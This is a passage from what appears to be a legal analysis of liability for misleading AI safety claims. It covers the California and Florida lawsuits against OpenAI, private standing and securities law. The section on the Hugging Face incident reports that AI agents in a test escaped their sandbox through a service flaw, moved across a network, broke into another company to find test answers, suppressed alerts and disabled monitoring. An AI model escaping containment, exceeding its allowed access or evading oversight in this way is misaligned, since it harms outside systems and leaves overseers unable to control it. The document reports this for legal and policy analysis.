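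A developer might object that a system card describes research and isn't an advertisement. Nike once made a similar argument. In the 1990s, critics accused its suppliers in Asia of underpaying workers and exposing them to dangerous chemicals. Nike replied in press releases, letters to newspapers, and letters to university presidents and athletic directors, whose institutions were important customers. It said, among other things, that the workers received the wages local law required. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that these statements were false. Nike answered that it was taking part in a public debate, which the First Amendment protects even when a speaker gets facts wrong.

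In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which the First Amendment doesn't protect if it is false or misleading. The majority looked at the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike was a business addressing actual and potential customers, and it was making factual claims about its own operations that could promote its sales. The majority also thought Nike was well placed to check those claims. The dissenters objected that Nike could be held liable for mistakes in answering its critics, while the critics could make mistakes freely.

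The same reasoning fits most system cards. A developer knows how it ran its tests, publishes the card when it launches a product and expects business customers to read it. An academic paper by the same company on a general problem in testing would be further from commercial speech. *Kasky* has limits as a precedent. It binds only California's courts, and the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the constitutional question. The parties settled in 2003, before any court had decided whether Nike's statements were false.

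The FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the reading course "Hooked on Phonics", concerned the company's own privacy policy. The policy said that Gateway would not sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 Gateway began renting the information to marketers. It then changed the policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had given their details under the old one.

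The FTC alleged that Gateway's original promise became deceptive once the company broke it, and that applying the new policy to information it already held was an unfair practice. It also alleged that failing to tell customers about the change was deceptive, because Gateway had promised to notify them. Gateway settled, agreed not to do these things again and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the information.

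*Gateway* doesn't stop a developer from weakening its safety framework before it releases the next model. Gateway's customers had already handed over something valuable in reliance on the promise, and they couldn't take it back. The closest equivalent would be a developer that sold a hospital a year's access on the promise that it would publish error rates with each update, then withdrew the promise halfway through. Even then, the FTC would be relying on a settlement, which isn't binding precedent.

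### The Hugging Face incident

The test that led to California's lawsuit measured how well OpenAI's models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. This is a sensible way to measure ability, since a model that refuses to attack would get a misleadingly low score, but it makes containment much more important. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service for fetching software libraries. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, found a previously unknown flaw in that service. From there they moved from computer to computer through the company's research network until they reached one with internet access.

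According to OpenAI, the models reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, then disclosed it on 16 July 2026. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

California's account is more detailed. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, carrying out roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days.

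### What does California allege?

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It accuses them of misleading and endangering the public.

The state alleges that OpenAI told people it ran experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and used sandboxes strong enough to hold them. In its complaint, the state calls these assurances misleading. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems, and that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous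 monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for.

A court could test some of these assurances more easily than others. "Constant oversight" is close to a statement of fact, and monitoring records could show whether there were hours when no person or program was watching. "Robust" might be puffery if it stood alone, but the Preparedness Framework gives it a more definite meaning. Whether a sandbox is strong enough is still partly a matter of judgement, and OpenAI can say that nobody knew about the flaw its models exploited. The earlier warning signs are therefore important to the state's case, because once OpenAI had evidence of escapes, it no longer had a good basis for repeating the assurance.

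The state could have trouble showing that the statements were material. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft emails may not care how well OpenAI isolates its experiments, and the attack harmed a company that was not relying on the statements as a consumer. The state would do better to point to businesses that give OpenAI's agents access to their systems, because they have an obvious reason to care whether OpenAI can control an agent and would notice if one escaped.

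The deception claim is only part of the lawsuit. The Unfair Competition Law also forbids unfair practices and unlawful ones, meaning those that break another law. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The complaint mentions code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

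California's second claim is for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* summarises the state's argument that OpenAI impeded Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services. The state also argues that unsafe testing's potential harm outweighs its social value. A developer that had published nothing about its sandbox could face the same claim, so the claim enforces a general duty of safe conduct rather than a self-set standard.

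California wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The state also seeks penalties, the return of money or property obtained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to monitor could matter more than the money, because OpenAI would need the court's permission to change it.

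### The dispute over the subpoenas

Before suing, California Attorney General Bonta's office had tried to get the facts by subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. It served one on OpenAI on 30 September as part of what Bonta called a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information about the incident and its response (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

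Six weeks later the state alleged that OpenAI had "failed to substantially comply". The California Attorney General wrote in the complaint that OpenAI had responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state said it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

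OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, the company says it briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts could be true, since a company can brief investigators many times and still withhold the records they need to check what it told them. The figure of 80 counts losses of control that OpenAI reported, some of which may have harmed nobody outside the company.

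OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that California seemed to be singling it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July and to stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This defense may help OpenAI argue that it behaved no worse than its industry. It doesn't answer the deception claim, because rivals having the same problem doesn't make an assurance of constant oversight any more accurate. It is also somewhat at odds with OpenAI's description of the attack as "unprecedented", since the state argues that a known risk was foreseeable.

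No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

### Has California sued under SB 53?

The complaint does not make a separate claim under SB 53. Its title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and it seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The state might still be able to base a claim on a breach of SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices, but neither Headwaters Wire nor IBTimes UK mentions such an argument in its account of the claims.

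SB 53 forbids exactly what OpenAI allegedly did, which was fail to follow its own framework. But to bring the case under SB 53, the state would first have had to establish which OpenAI document was the binding framework, what that document required and whether the case concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can use the Preparedness Framework as evidence of what OpenAI told the public, whether or not OpenAI designated it under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also has no general exemption like SB 53's for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

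SB 53's narrow duty to report incidents may not have applied to the attack either. KQED writes that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only a model that deceives its developer during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception. OpenAI might have had to report the models' behavior if they deceived its monitors seriously enough to meet the law's definition of an incident.

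### How many violations is one misleading statement?

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so whether the total is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size depends on how the court counts violations. The table uses numbers from the complaint where they exist, but the figures of ten statements and a million readers are invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
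|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading statement | 10 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| A loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| A hostile action | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
| A Californian who read a misleading statement | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

California courts have often preferred larger counts of violations in deception cases. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard the misrepresentations, not the number of separate false statements. Later courts have looked for a count that suits the kind of violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set a penalty of $1,250 per violation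 and counted, among other things, copies of the marketing material and instructions in circulation.

The state probably couldn't get billions of dollars for one paragraph on a website. It would have to estimate how many Californians saw the paragraph, and the judge must consider the defendant's wealth and how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines. But how a court counts violations matters far more than the $2,500 limit for each one. A widely read launch post could expose a developer to a much larger penalty than the same sentence on page 140 of a system card.

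### Florida, the eight states and the FTC

On 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks, suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving people about the dangers of ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

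The central claim, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises it, is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings. OpenAI could argue that "safe" is vague enough to be puffery. The allegation that staff warned the company internally is therefore important, because it would let Florida compare the advertising with those warnings.

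Florida later asked for something closer to a testing rule, which is a lot to seek through a temporary order in a case about a chatbot's marketing. According to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would halt OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversaw it. If a judge granted it, OpenAI would have to accept the kind of outside check that California's legislature dropped from SB 53.

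A bipartisan group of eight states filed more lawsuits against OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users, including teenagers. The suits allege that the company deceived adults as well. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT. These cases could test broad assurances about a product's safety, but California's is the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters.

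Myrow reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation after the Hugging Face attack, and warns that such investigations can take years. The FTC can demand documents and written answers from a company it suspects of breaking the law, and ask a court to enforce the demand. It can also order companies to file special reports for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. It used this power in September 2025, when it asked OpenAI and six other companies how they measured, tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children.

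The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It more often obtains an order, by settlement or after a hearing, and seeks penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2011, for instance, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The FTC could use a similar order to turn an AI developer's vague assurance about testing into a specific legal duty, but serious penalties would come only if the developer then broke the order.

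### Commitments to the Attorney General

OpenAI had already made some safety commitments to California. It was founded as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent months reviewing its plan to restructure its business as a for-profit company. They could have complicated the plan or perhaps stopped it. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI that neither it nor the industry was where it needed to be on safety. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, left the details to the company, telling The San Francisco Standard, "We leave it to them for the how" (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025).

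Bonta allowed the restructuring in October 2025 after OpenAI signed an agreement with his office. Under it, the nonprofit keeps control of the business. A safety and security committee can require further safeguards or stop a release, and on safety questions the directors must consider OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report in Politico, calls the agreement binding.

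The agreement avoids Hobbes's problem, because OpenAI made the commitments to somebody else, and in return for something it wanted.

But the agreement mainly covers who makes safety decisions, and much less what the public will learn from them. OpenAI would plainly have broken the agreement if the committee never met, but could claim to have kept it if the committee met, read a misleading report on the five test runs and approved the release. The committee is also part of OpenAI, so the best evidence of how carefully it worked would be inside the organisation.

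Members of the public can't easily enforce a promise made to the Attorney General. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. The coalition could publish a letter, but the decision was Bonta's. One member was Economic Security California, whose director said in an Economic Security Project press release that OpenAI had shown "blatant disregard for its nonprofit status". In the lawsuit he filed in November, Bonta named the nonprofit as a defendant but did not make breach of the 2025 agreement a separate claim.

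### What could discovery reveal?

If the case goes ahead, each side can demand evidence from the other in a process called discovery. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". The state could request documents and written answers from OpenAI, and question its staff under oath.

Monitoring logs and alerts from the weeks before the attack would be the most useful records for checking the claim about constant oversight. The state could compare their dates with those of OpenAI's public assurances. If an engineer reported an escape on a Monday and the company repeated the assurance that Wednesday, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it had a reasonable basis. Drafts could also show whether someone removed a warning before publication. Software usually leaves a more detailed record than the conversations between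 officials that Accardi had to prove.

Discovery could also expose the developer that published only its best run, if the company still had the logs of the other four. However, the evidence has to be relevant to the claims, so a case about sandbox escapes wouldn't normally let California search through every test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

The records also have to survive. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that they are also asking for more transparency. Preservation matters especially for AI systems because developers routinely replace models and delete large logs to save space.

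The public may see little of what the state finds. Companies often obtain protective orders that keep trade secrets and security details confidential, and documents the parties exchange don't become public unless someone files them in court or uses them at trial. If OpenAI settles early, the public may get only a press release, even if the state has learned a great deal. Bonta could ask for publication of the main findings as a condition of any settlement.

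### Does liability reward silence?

If a developer can be liable for what it says but rarely for saying nothing, its lawyers have a reason to disclose less in its system card. Nike blamed the *Kasky* ruling when it decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. In 2005 it published a new report that named more than 700 of its factories, which gave outsiders a much better way to check its claims than the letters and press releases had. By then, however, California voters had made it much harder for people in Kasky's position to sue.

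Deception law discourages reassurances much more than admissions. A developer takes a risk when it writes, for example, that it watches every test. It is unlikely to deceive anyone by admitting that its monitoring is inadequate, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. If lawyers delete an assurance because the company can't support it, readers lose nothing of value.

Admissions carry a different risk, because the state can use them as evidence. California's complaint relies on OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control. According to the Associated Press, it also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, but noted that other developers may have had them too. A rival that had kept quiet about a similar escape would have been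 harder to sue. This is the best reason to take seriously OpenAI's objection that it was singled out, although Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI explained it.

Courts and prosecutors can reduce this incentive by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty and concealment as a reason for a higher one. The Unfair Competition Law allows this because it requires judges to consider whether misconduct was wilful and how long it lasted. But a developer deciding what to publish can't be sure that a judge will be lenient years later.

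A legal minimum for disclosure would help more, because a developer couldn't avoid liability by publishing nothing. SB 53 provides part of one, but it requires summaries of risk assessments, not full test records. A large developer worried by California's lawsuit could remove the sentence about constant oversight from its next system card, replace its test scores with a short, cautious summary, and probably still comply with the law.

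## Who other than a government can bring a claim?

Private claimants, unlike California's Attorney General, usually have to show a loss of their own before they can sue over a misleading system card. SB 53 gives customers, investors and advocacy groups no direct right to sue over a missing or false report, so they have to rely on older laws about unfair competition, advertising, contracts and securities. Most readers of a system card have not bought or invested in anything because of it, so these laws give them no claim.

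### Advocacy groups

When Marc Kasky sued Nike, any Californian could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. In 2004, after complaints that lawyers were suing small businesses without a real client, voters limited private claims to people who have suffered an "injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the practice. The loss can be tiny. A private claimant who wins can get an injunction or their money back, but not damages or civil penalties.

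An advocacy group rarely buys the product it complains about, so it must show another kind of loss to bring a claim. The California Medical Association, which represents more than 37,000 doctors, objected when the health insurer Aetna tried to stop doctors in its network from referring patients outside it. The association's lawyer estimated that staff spent 200 to 250 hours on the problem, including time spent writing a guide for members and asking state regulators to act. Aetna argued that the association had lost nothing because the policy applied only to doctors.

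In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (Evans, 2023), a unanimous California Supreme Court held that an organisation loses money or property when it diverts salaried staff to counter a threat to its mission, because their time has economic value. The mission must be genuine and older than the dispute, and time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it doesn't count. The court doubted that a newly invented group could qualify after "a brief stint of advocacy". The ruling let the association continue its case without deciding whether Aetna had done anything unlawful.

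Four nonprofits are now using this theory against AI developers. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They claim to have diverted resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, and want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new ones, according to Boston 25 News. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. They cite attacks by AI agents and executives' remarks about catastrophe as evidence.

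Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971, can easily show that its mission predates the dispute. A group set up to warn about AI may find it harder to prove that it diverted resources to the dispute, because it would probably have spent the same hours on AI anyway. The best evidence would be that it cancelled a project or reassigned an employee before its lawyers began preparing the case.

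The companies can also argue that diverting resources should not give a group standing to sue. The 2004 amendment borrowed its "injury in fact" test from federal constitutional law, and Evans relied partly on federal cases that let groups sue over diverted resources. A year later, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court read those cases narrowly and held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by researching and campaigning against something. A San Francisco trial judge must still follow the California Supreme Court's reading of a California statute, but the companies could ask that court to reconsider its reading.

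The remedy may be a bigger problem than standing. A judge would have to find five companies' research unlawful and then supervise a halt to it, which many judges would prefer to leave to legislators. Because the groups object to development itself, winning wouldn't make any developer report its tests accurately.

A suit over reporting could ask for much less, such as publication of a missing result, but causation would also be hard to show. In California, a private claimant who alleges that a statement was fraudulent must have relied on it, so a watchdog that distrusted the system card from the start would not meet this requirement.

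The watchdog would do better to sue under the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices. California courts often let private claimants use it to sue over breaches of other statutes, even ones that give them no right to sue directly. Suppose a nonprofit that advises hospitals on software normally uses developers' published results. A developer leaves out an assessment that SB 53 requires, so the nonprofit takes two employees off another project for three weeks to run the tests itself. The nonprofit lost that staff time because of the omission, and would have lost it even if it had never gone to court.

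The developer would answer that SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek penalties. That may not defeat the nonprofit's claim, because the nonprofit would be seeking an injunction instead, but courts have not decided whether SB 53 rules out such a claim.

### Users and donors

A customer can more easily show a loss. Evans describes an earlier case, *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), about locks with an allegedly false "Made in U.S.A." label. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that buyers had lost money if, with an accurate label, they would have paid less or not bought the locks at all.

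A subscriber who chose a chatbot because its developer reported a 95% refusal rate in the system card could make the same argument. Such a subscriber would be hard to find, since few people read a system card before paying $20 a month. The claim would be much stronger if the developer had repeated the figure in its advertising.

The sums are also small. If a $240 annual subscription was worth 5% less at the true rate than at the reported one, each subscriber lost $12. Few people would sue over $12, but a class action for a million subscribers would be worth $12 million. Companies often try to prevent class actions with terms of service that require each customer to arbitrate individually. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a term that barred customers from seeking an injunction for the public's benefit in either court or arbitration. A single subscriber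 might therefore still get an order requiring the company to correct the figure.

People harmed by a model can sue its developer even if they never read anything about the model. In November 2025, six adults and one teenager, or their families, sued OpenAI over suicides and harmful delusions that they blamed on ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. Tech Justice Law Project's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) classes these as product liability cases, in which plaintiffs can win damages if a defective product injured them. The plaintiffs must prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when a person's distress may have had several causes. Internal test results could show what OpenAI knew, but a developer that published all its results accurately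 could still be liable for a defective product.

Donors may be able to sue if a charity took their money under false pretences. Elon Musk claimed that OpenAI had accepted his donations and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reports that a jury rejected the case in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. Similar delays could defeat claims about safety frameworks, because a developer can weaken a promise a little with each amendment, and someone who waits until the breach is obvious may miss the deadline.

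### Business customers

A business that wants to hold a developer to its system card should name the card in the contract. Courts will generally treat a separate document as part of a contract if the contract clearly refers to it and both sides could easily find it. Many standard contracts instead have an "entire agreement" clause that excludes anything the seller said elsewhere.

A system card might also create a warranty. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, a seller's factual statement about goods becomes an express warranty if it forms part of the "basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to call it a warranty, and the buyer doesn't have to prove the seller knew the statement was false. But these rules cover goods, and a court may well decide that access to a model over the internet is a service. The developer has probably also supplied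 the model "as is".

The wording of the claim matters too. A hospital that relied on a published refusal rate of 95%, when that was only the best of five runs, would have to argue about what the figure implied. If it had enough bargaining power, it could ask for this instead:

> The model version named in Annex B will refuse at least 90% of the requests in Annex C, averaged over five consecutive runs. The customer may repeat the test at any time.

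If the five runs gave 95%, 88%, 86%, 84% and 82%, the average would be 87%. The developer would be in breach, and the hospital could find that out for itself.

Contracts often cap what the customer can recover, for example at a year's fees. If a hospital with that cap pays $400,000 a year and spends $900,000 checking and correcting records after an AI model fails, it can recover at most $400,000. The public may learn nothing, because the two sides can settle in private.

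### Competitors

Rival developers are more likely than most customers to notice a suspicious test score. Under the Lanham Act, a federal statute on trademarks and advertising, a company can sue a competitor whose false advertising reduces its sales or damages its reputation. The company suing can win an injunction, damages and sometimes the competitor's profits.

In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute over how slowly different brands of turf grass grew, the federal appeals court for California held that a competitor can prove an advertising claim that cites a test false by showing that the test was too unreliable to support the claim, or that even a reliable test doesn't prove what the seller says it does. A rival could use the second argument against a developer that advertised its best run as the model's normal refusal rate.

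The rival must first persuade the court that the statement was commercial advertising. A launch post that compares two products would probably qualify, but a technical appendix might not. The rival may also hesitate to sue because the defendant could then demand records of the rival's own tests.

### Investors and Anthropic's prospectus

Now that Anthropic has gone public, many more people might sue if it misreports its testing. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83, that the offering raised $81.3 billion, and that the shares opened at $111.50. *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WLRN, 2026) adds that the seven founders sold more than 23 million of the shares.

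Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a false or misleading statement of material fact in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They can also sue if the filing omits a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Investors don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive, and they usually don't have to show that they read the document. They must show that their shares came from the offering, which gets harder once insiders start selling older shares.

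Section 11 also treats nobody as having paid more than the offering price. The later prices in this table are invented:

| Buyer | Price when the investor sues | Loss per share | Most that Section 11 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in the offering at $83 | $60 | $23 | $23 |
| Bought at the opening price of $111.50 | $90 | $21.50 | Nothing |
| Bought at the opening price of $111.50 | $60 | $51.50 | $23 |

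Anthropic's stock would have to fall about 26% from its opening price before anyone could recover anything under Section 11. But if it fell to $60 a share, the claims for all 980 million shares could total as much as $22.5 billion, far more than any likely penalty under SB 53. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that something other than the false statement caused part of the fall.

Investors would normally sue over statements made after the offering under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. They have to prove that the company knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the truth caused a loss when it came out. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. Half-truths are therefore the main legal risk for a developer under the rule, as they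 are under consumer protection law.

A system card can fall under Rule 10b-5 even though investors are not its main audience. In a 1998 case against the drug company Carter-Wallace, the federal appeals court in New York held that the rule could cover technical advertisements for a drug in medical journals, because analysts might use them to value the company. The investors eventually lost because they could not show that Carter-Wallace had known of the drug's danger when it ran the advertisements.

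Many lawsuits over company policies fail because the policies are too vague. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules, and praised integrity in its code of ethics. In 2016 regulators stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers after finding serious failures, and its share price fell. Investors sued, but in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) the appeals court in New York called the statements in the code "a textbook example of puffery". It thought no reasonable investor would read such general language as an assurance that Cigna was complying. Judges also worry that if a code of conduct counted as a guarantee, any employee's misconduct could become securities fraud.

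More specific statements can lead to a different result. The solar panel maker JinkoSolar described its pollution control equipment in its prospectus and said that teams monitored it 24 hours a day. In *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), the same court let investors sue because the company had allegedly failed to disclose that the equipment was not preventing serious pollution at the time. An AI developer that told investors about its "strong culture of safety" would probably be in Cigna's position, but one that told them it monitored every agent around the clock would be much closer to JinkoSolar's.

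Anthropic's public statements include both kinds. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) described how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, and almost any effort could count as "working towards" them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate provisions on risk reports, redactions and external review. If Anthropic told investors that it had followed one of these provisions for a particular model, investors could check that statement against a dated text.

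In the prospectus, Anthropic mostly warns investors about its testing. It describes decisions about whether a model is safe to release as judgement calls, and says it can't guarantee that it will identify every capability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s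 Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

These are striking admissions from a company that markets itself on safety, but they also give it good legal protection. Investors normally sue companies for understating risks, so a frightening prospectus is usually safer for the company than a reassuring one. If Anthropic discovers a dangerous ability after a release and its shares fall, it can point out that it warned investors of that risk. A writer for The State of AI argues, by contrast, that Anthropic used to benefit commercially from talking about danger, and that putting the same warnings in a prospectus exposes it to liability.

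A warning can still mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors pursue such a claim against Facebook. The company had warned that outsiders might misuse people's data when, according to the investors, it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. If Anthropic's staff had already found that its alignment tests no longer worked, writing that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" would risk a similar claim.

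Anthropic also assured investors in the prospectus that it has strict guardrails and trusted access programmes to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. An investor could challenge this statement if Anthropic had known that its guardrails were not working for a large group of customers. Anthropic has partly protected itself here too, by warning that people may get around its safeguards or disable them by accident.

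Anthropic's promises about slowing down are harder to break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to accept outside evaluators inside the company, but making other steps to pace AI development conditional on the whole industry taking them. As long as one major rival refuses, Anthropic can decline to take those steps without contradicting what it told investors.

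Anthropic's prospectus has to tell investors what could hurt their investment, and Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks* that it says little about the risks to everyone else. A misstated refusal rate could endanger a hospital's patients without moving the share price of a company worth well over $1 trillion, and then no investor would have a loss to claim.

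Shareholders can also ask to inspect company records under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing for which they already have some credible evidence. A 2025 amendment limited inspection mostly to formal documents such as board minutes. The minutes could show whether directors had seen a test result before approving a release, but they probably wouldn't include the test logs.

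Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. At least every two years, they must report to shareholders on how well the company has promoted that benefit, using standards that the board chooses. Shareholders in a listed company can sue over the balancing duty if they hold $2 million of its stock, which was about 18,000 shares at Anthropic's opening price. But courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless the decision was wholly unreasonable. Shareholders also can't easily vote the directors out, as Anthropic warns in its filing (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*).

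### Customers, insurers and public buyers

Customers can demand evidence before they buy, whether or not they could sue afterwards. The clearest precedent is the SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant assesses a company's controls over things like security and confidentiality. No general American law requires software companies to get one, but many large businesses won't buy without it. OpenAI and Anthropic both obtain these reports and share them with customers, usually in confidence. This suggests that buyers can make an outside audit routine. But a SOC 2 report covers how a company protects its systems and data, not whether its model refuses dangerous requests. There is much less evidence that customers have changed what developers publish about model evaluations.

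In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to request documentation such as model or system cards when they buy large language models. Since the main developers already published these cards, the instruction may have changed little. Governments can also use their buying power for other purposes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, was about the company's limits on military use, not its test reports. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, but those customers would not necessarily ask for better evaluations.

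Insurers could in principle charge less to developers that let outsiders check their tests, as they do in other fields, such as for buildings with sprinklers. But they must first be willing to cover the risk, and in late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

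The prospect of selling shares may also influence developers. OpenAI had planned to go public in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had delayed the offering to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Because of the delay, OpenAI has not yet had to publish its own prospectus.

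## What must an evaluation report contain before a reader can test it?

Anyone who wants to challenge a system card, whether in court or in a blog post, needs a sentence in it that evidence could contradict. "The model does not have expert-level laboratory skills" is not such a sentence, because it leaves open which version of the model the developer means, which skills it tested and which experts it had in mind. This invented version gives a critic much more to work with:

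> We tested Model 4.1, the version we released on 4 May, with its safeguards switched off. It could search the web and had one attempt per question. It correctly answered 62 of 100 questions about why virology experiments had failed. Twelve virologists averaged 70% on the same questions. Before the test, we told the UK's AI Security Institute that we would treat a true score below 70% as evidence that the model lacks this skill, because diagnosing a failed experiment is easier on paper than in a laboratory.

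Each detail takes away an excuse that the developer could otherwise use if someone else got a different result.

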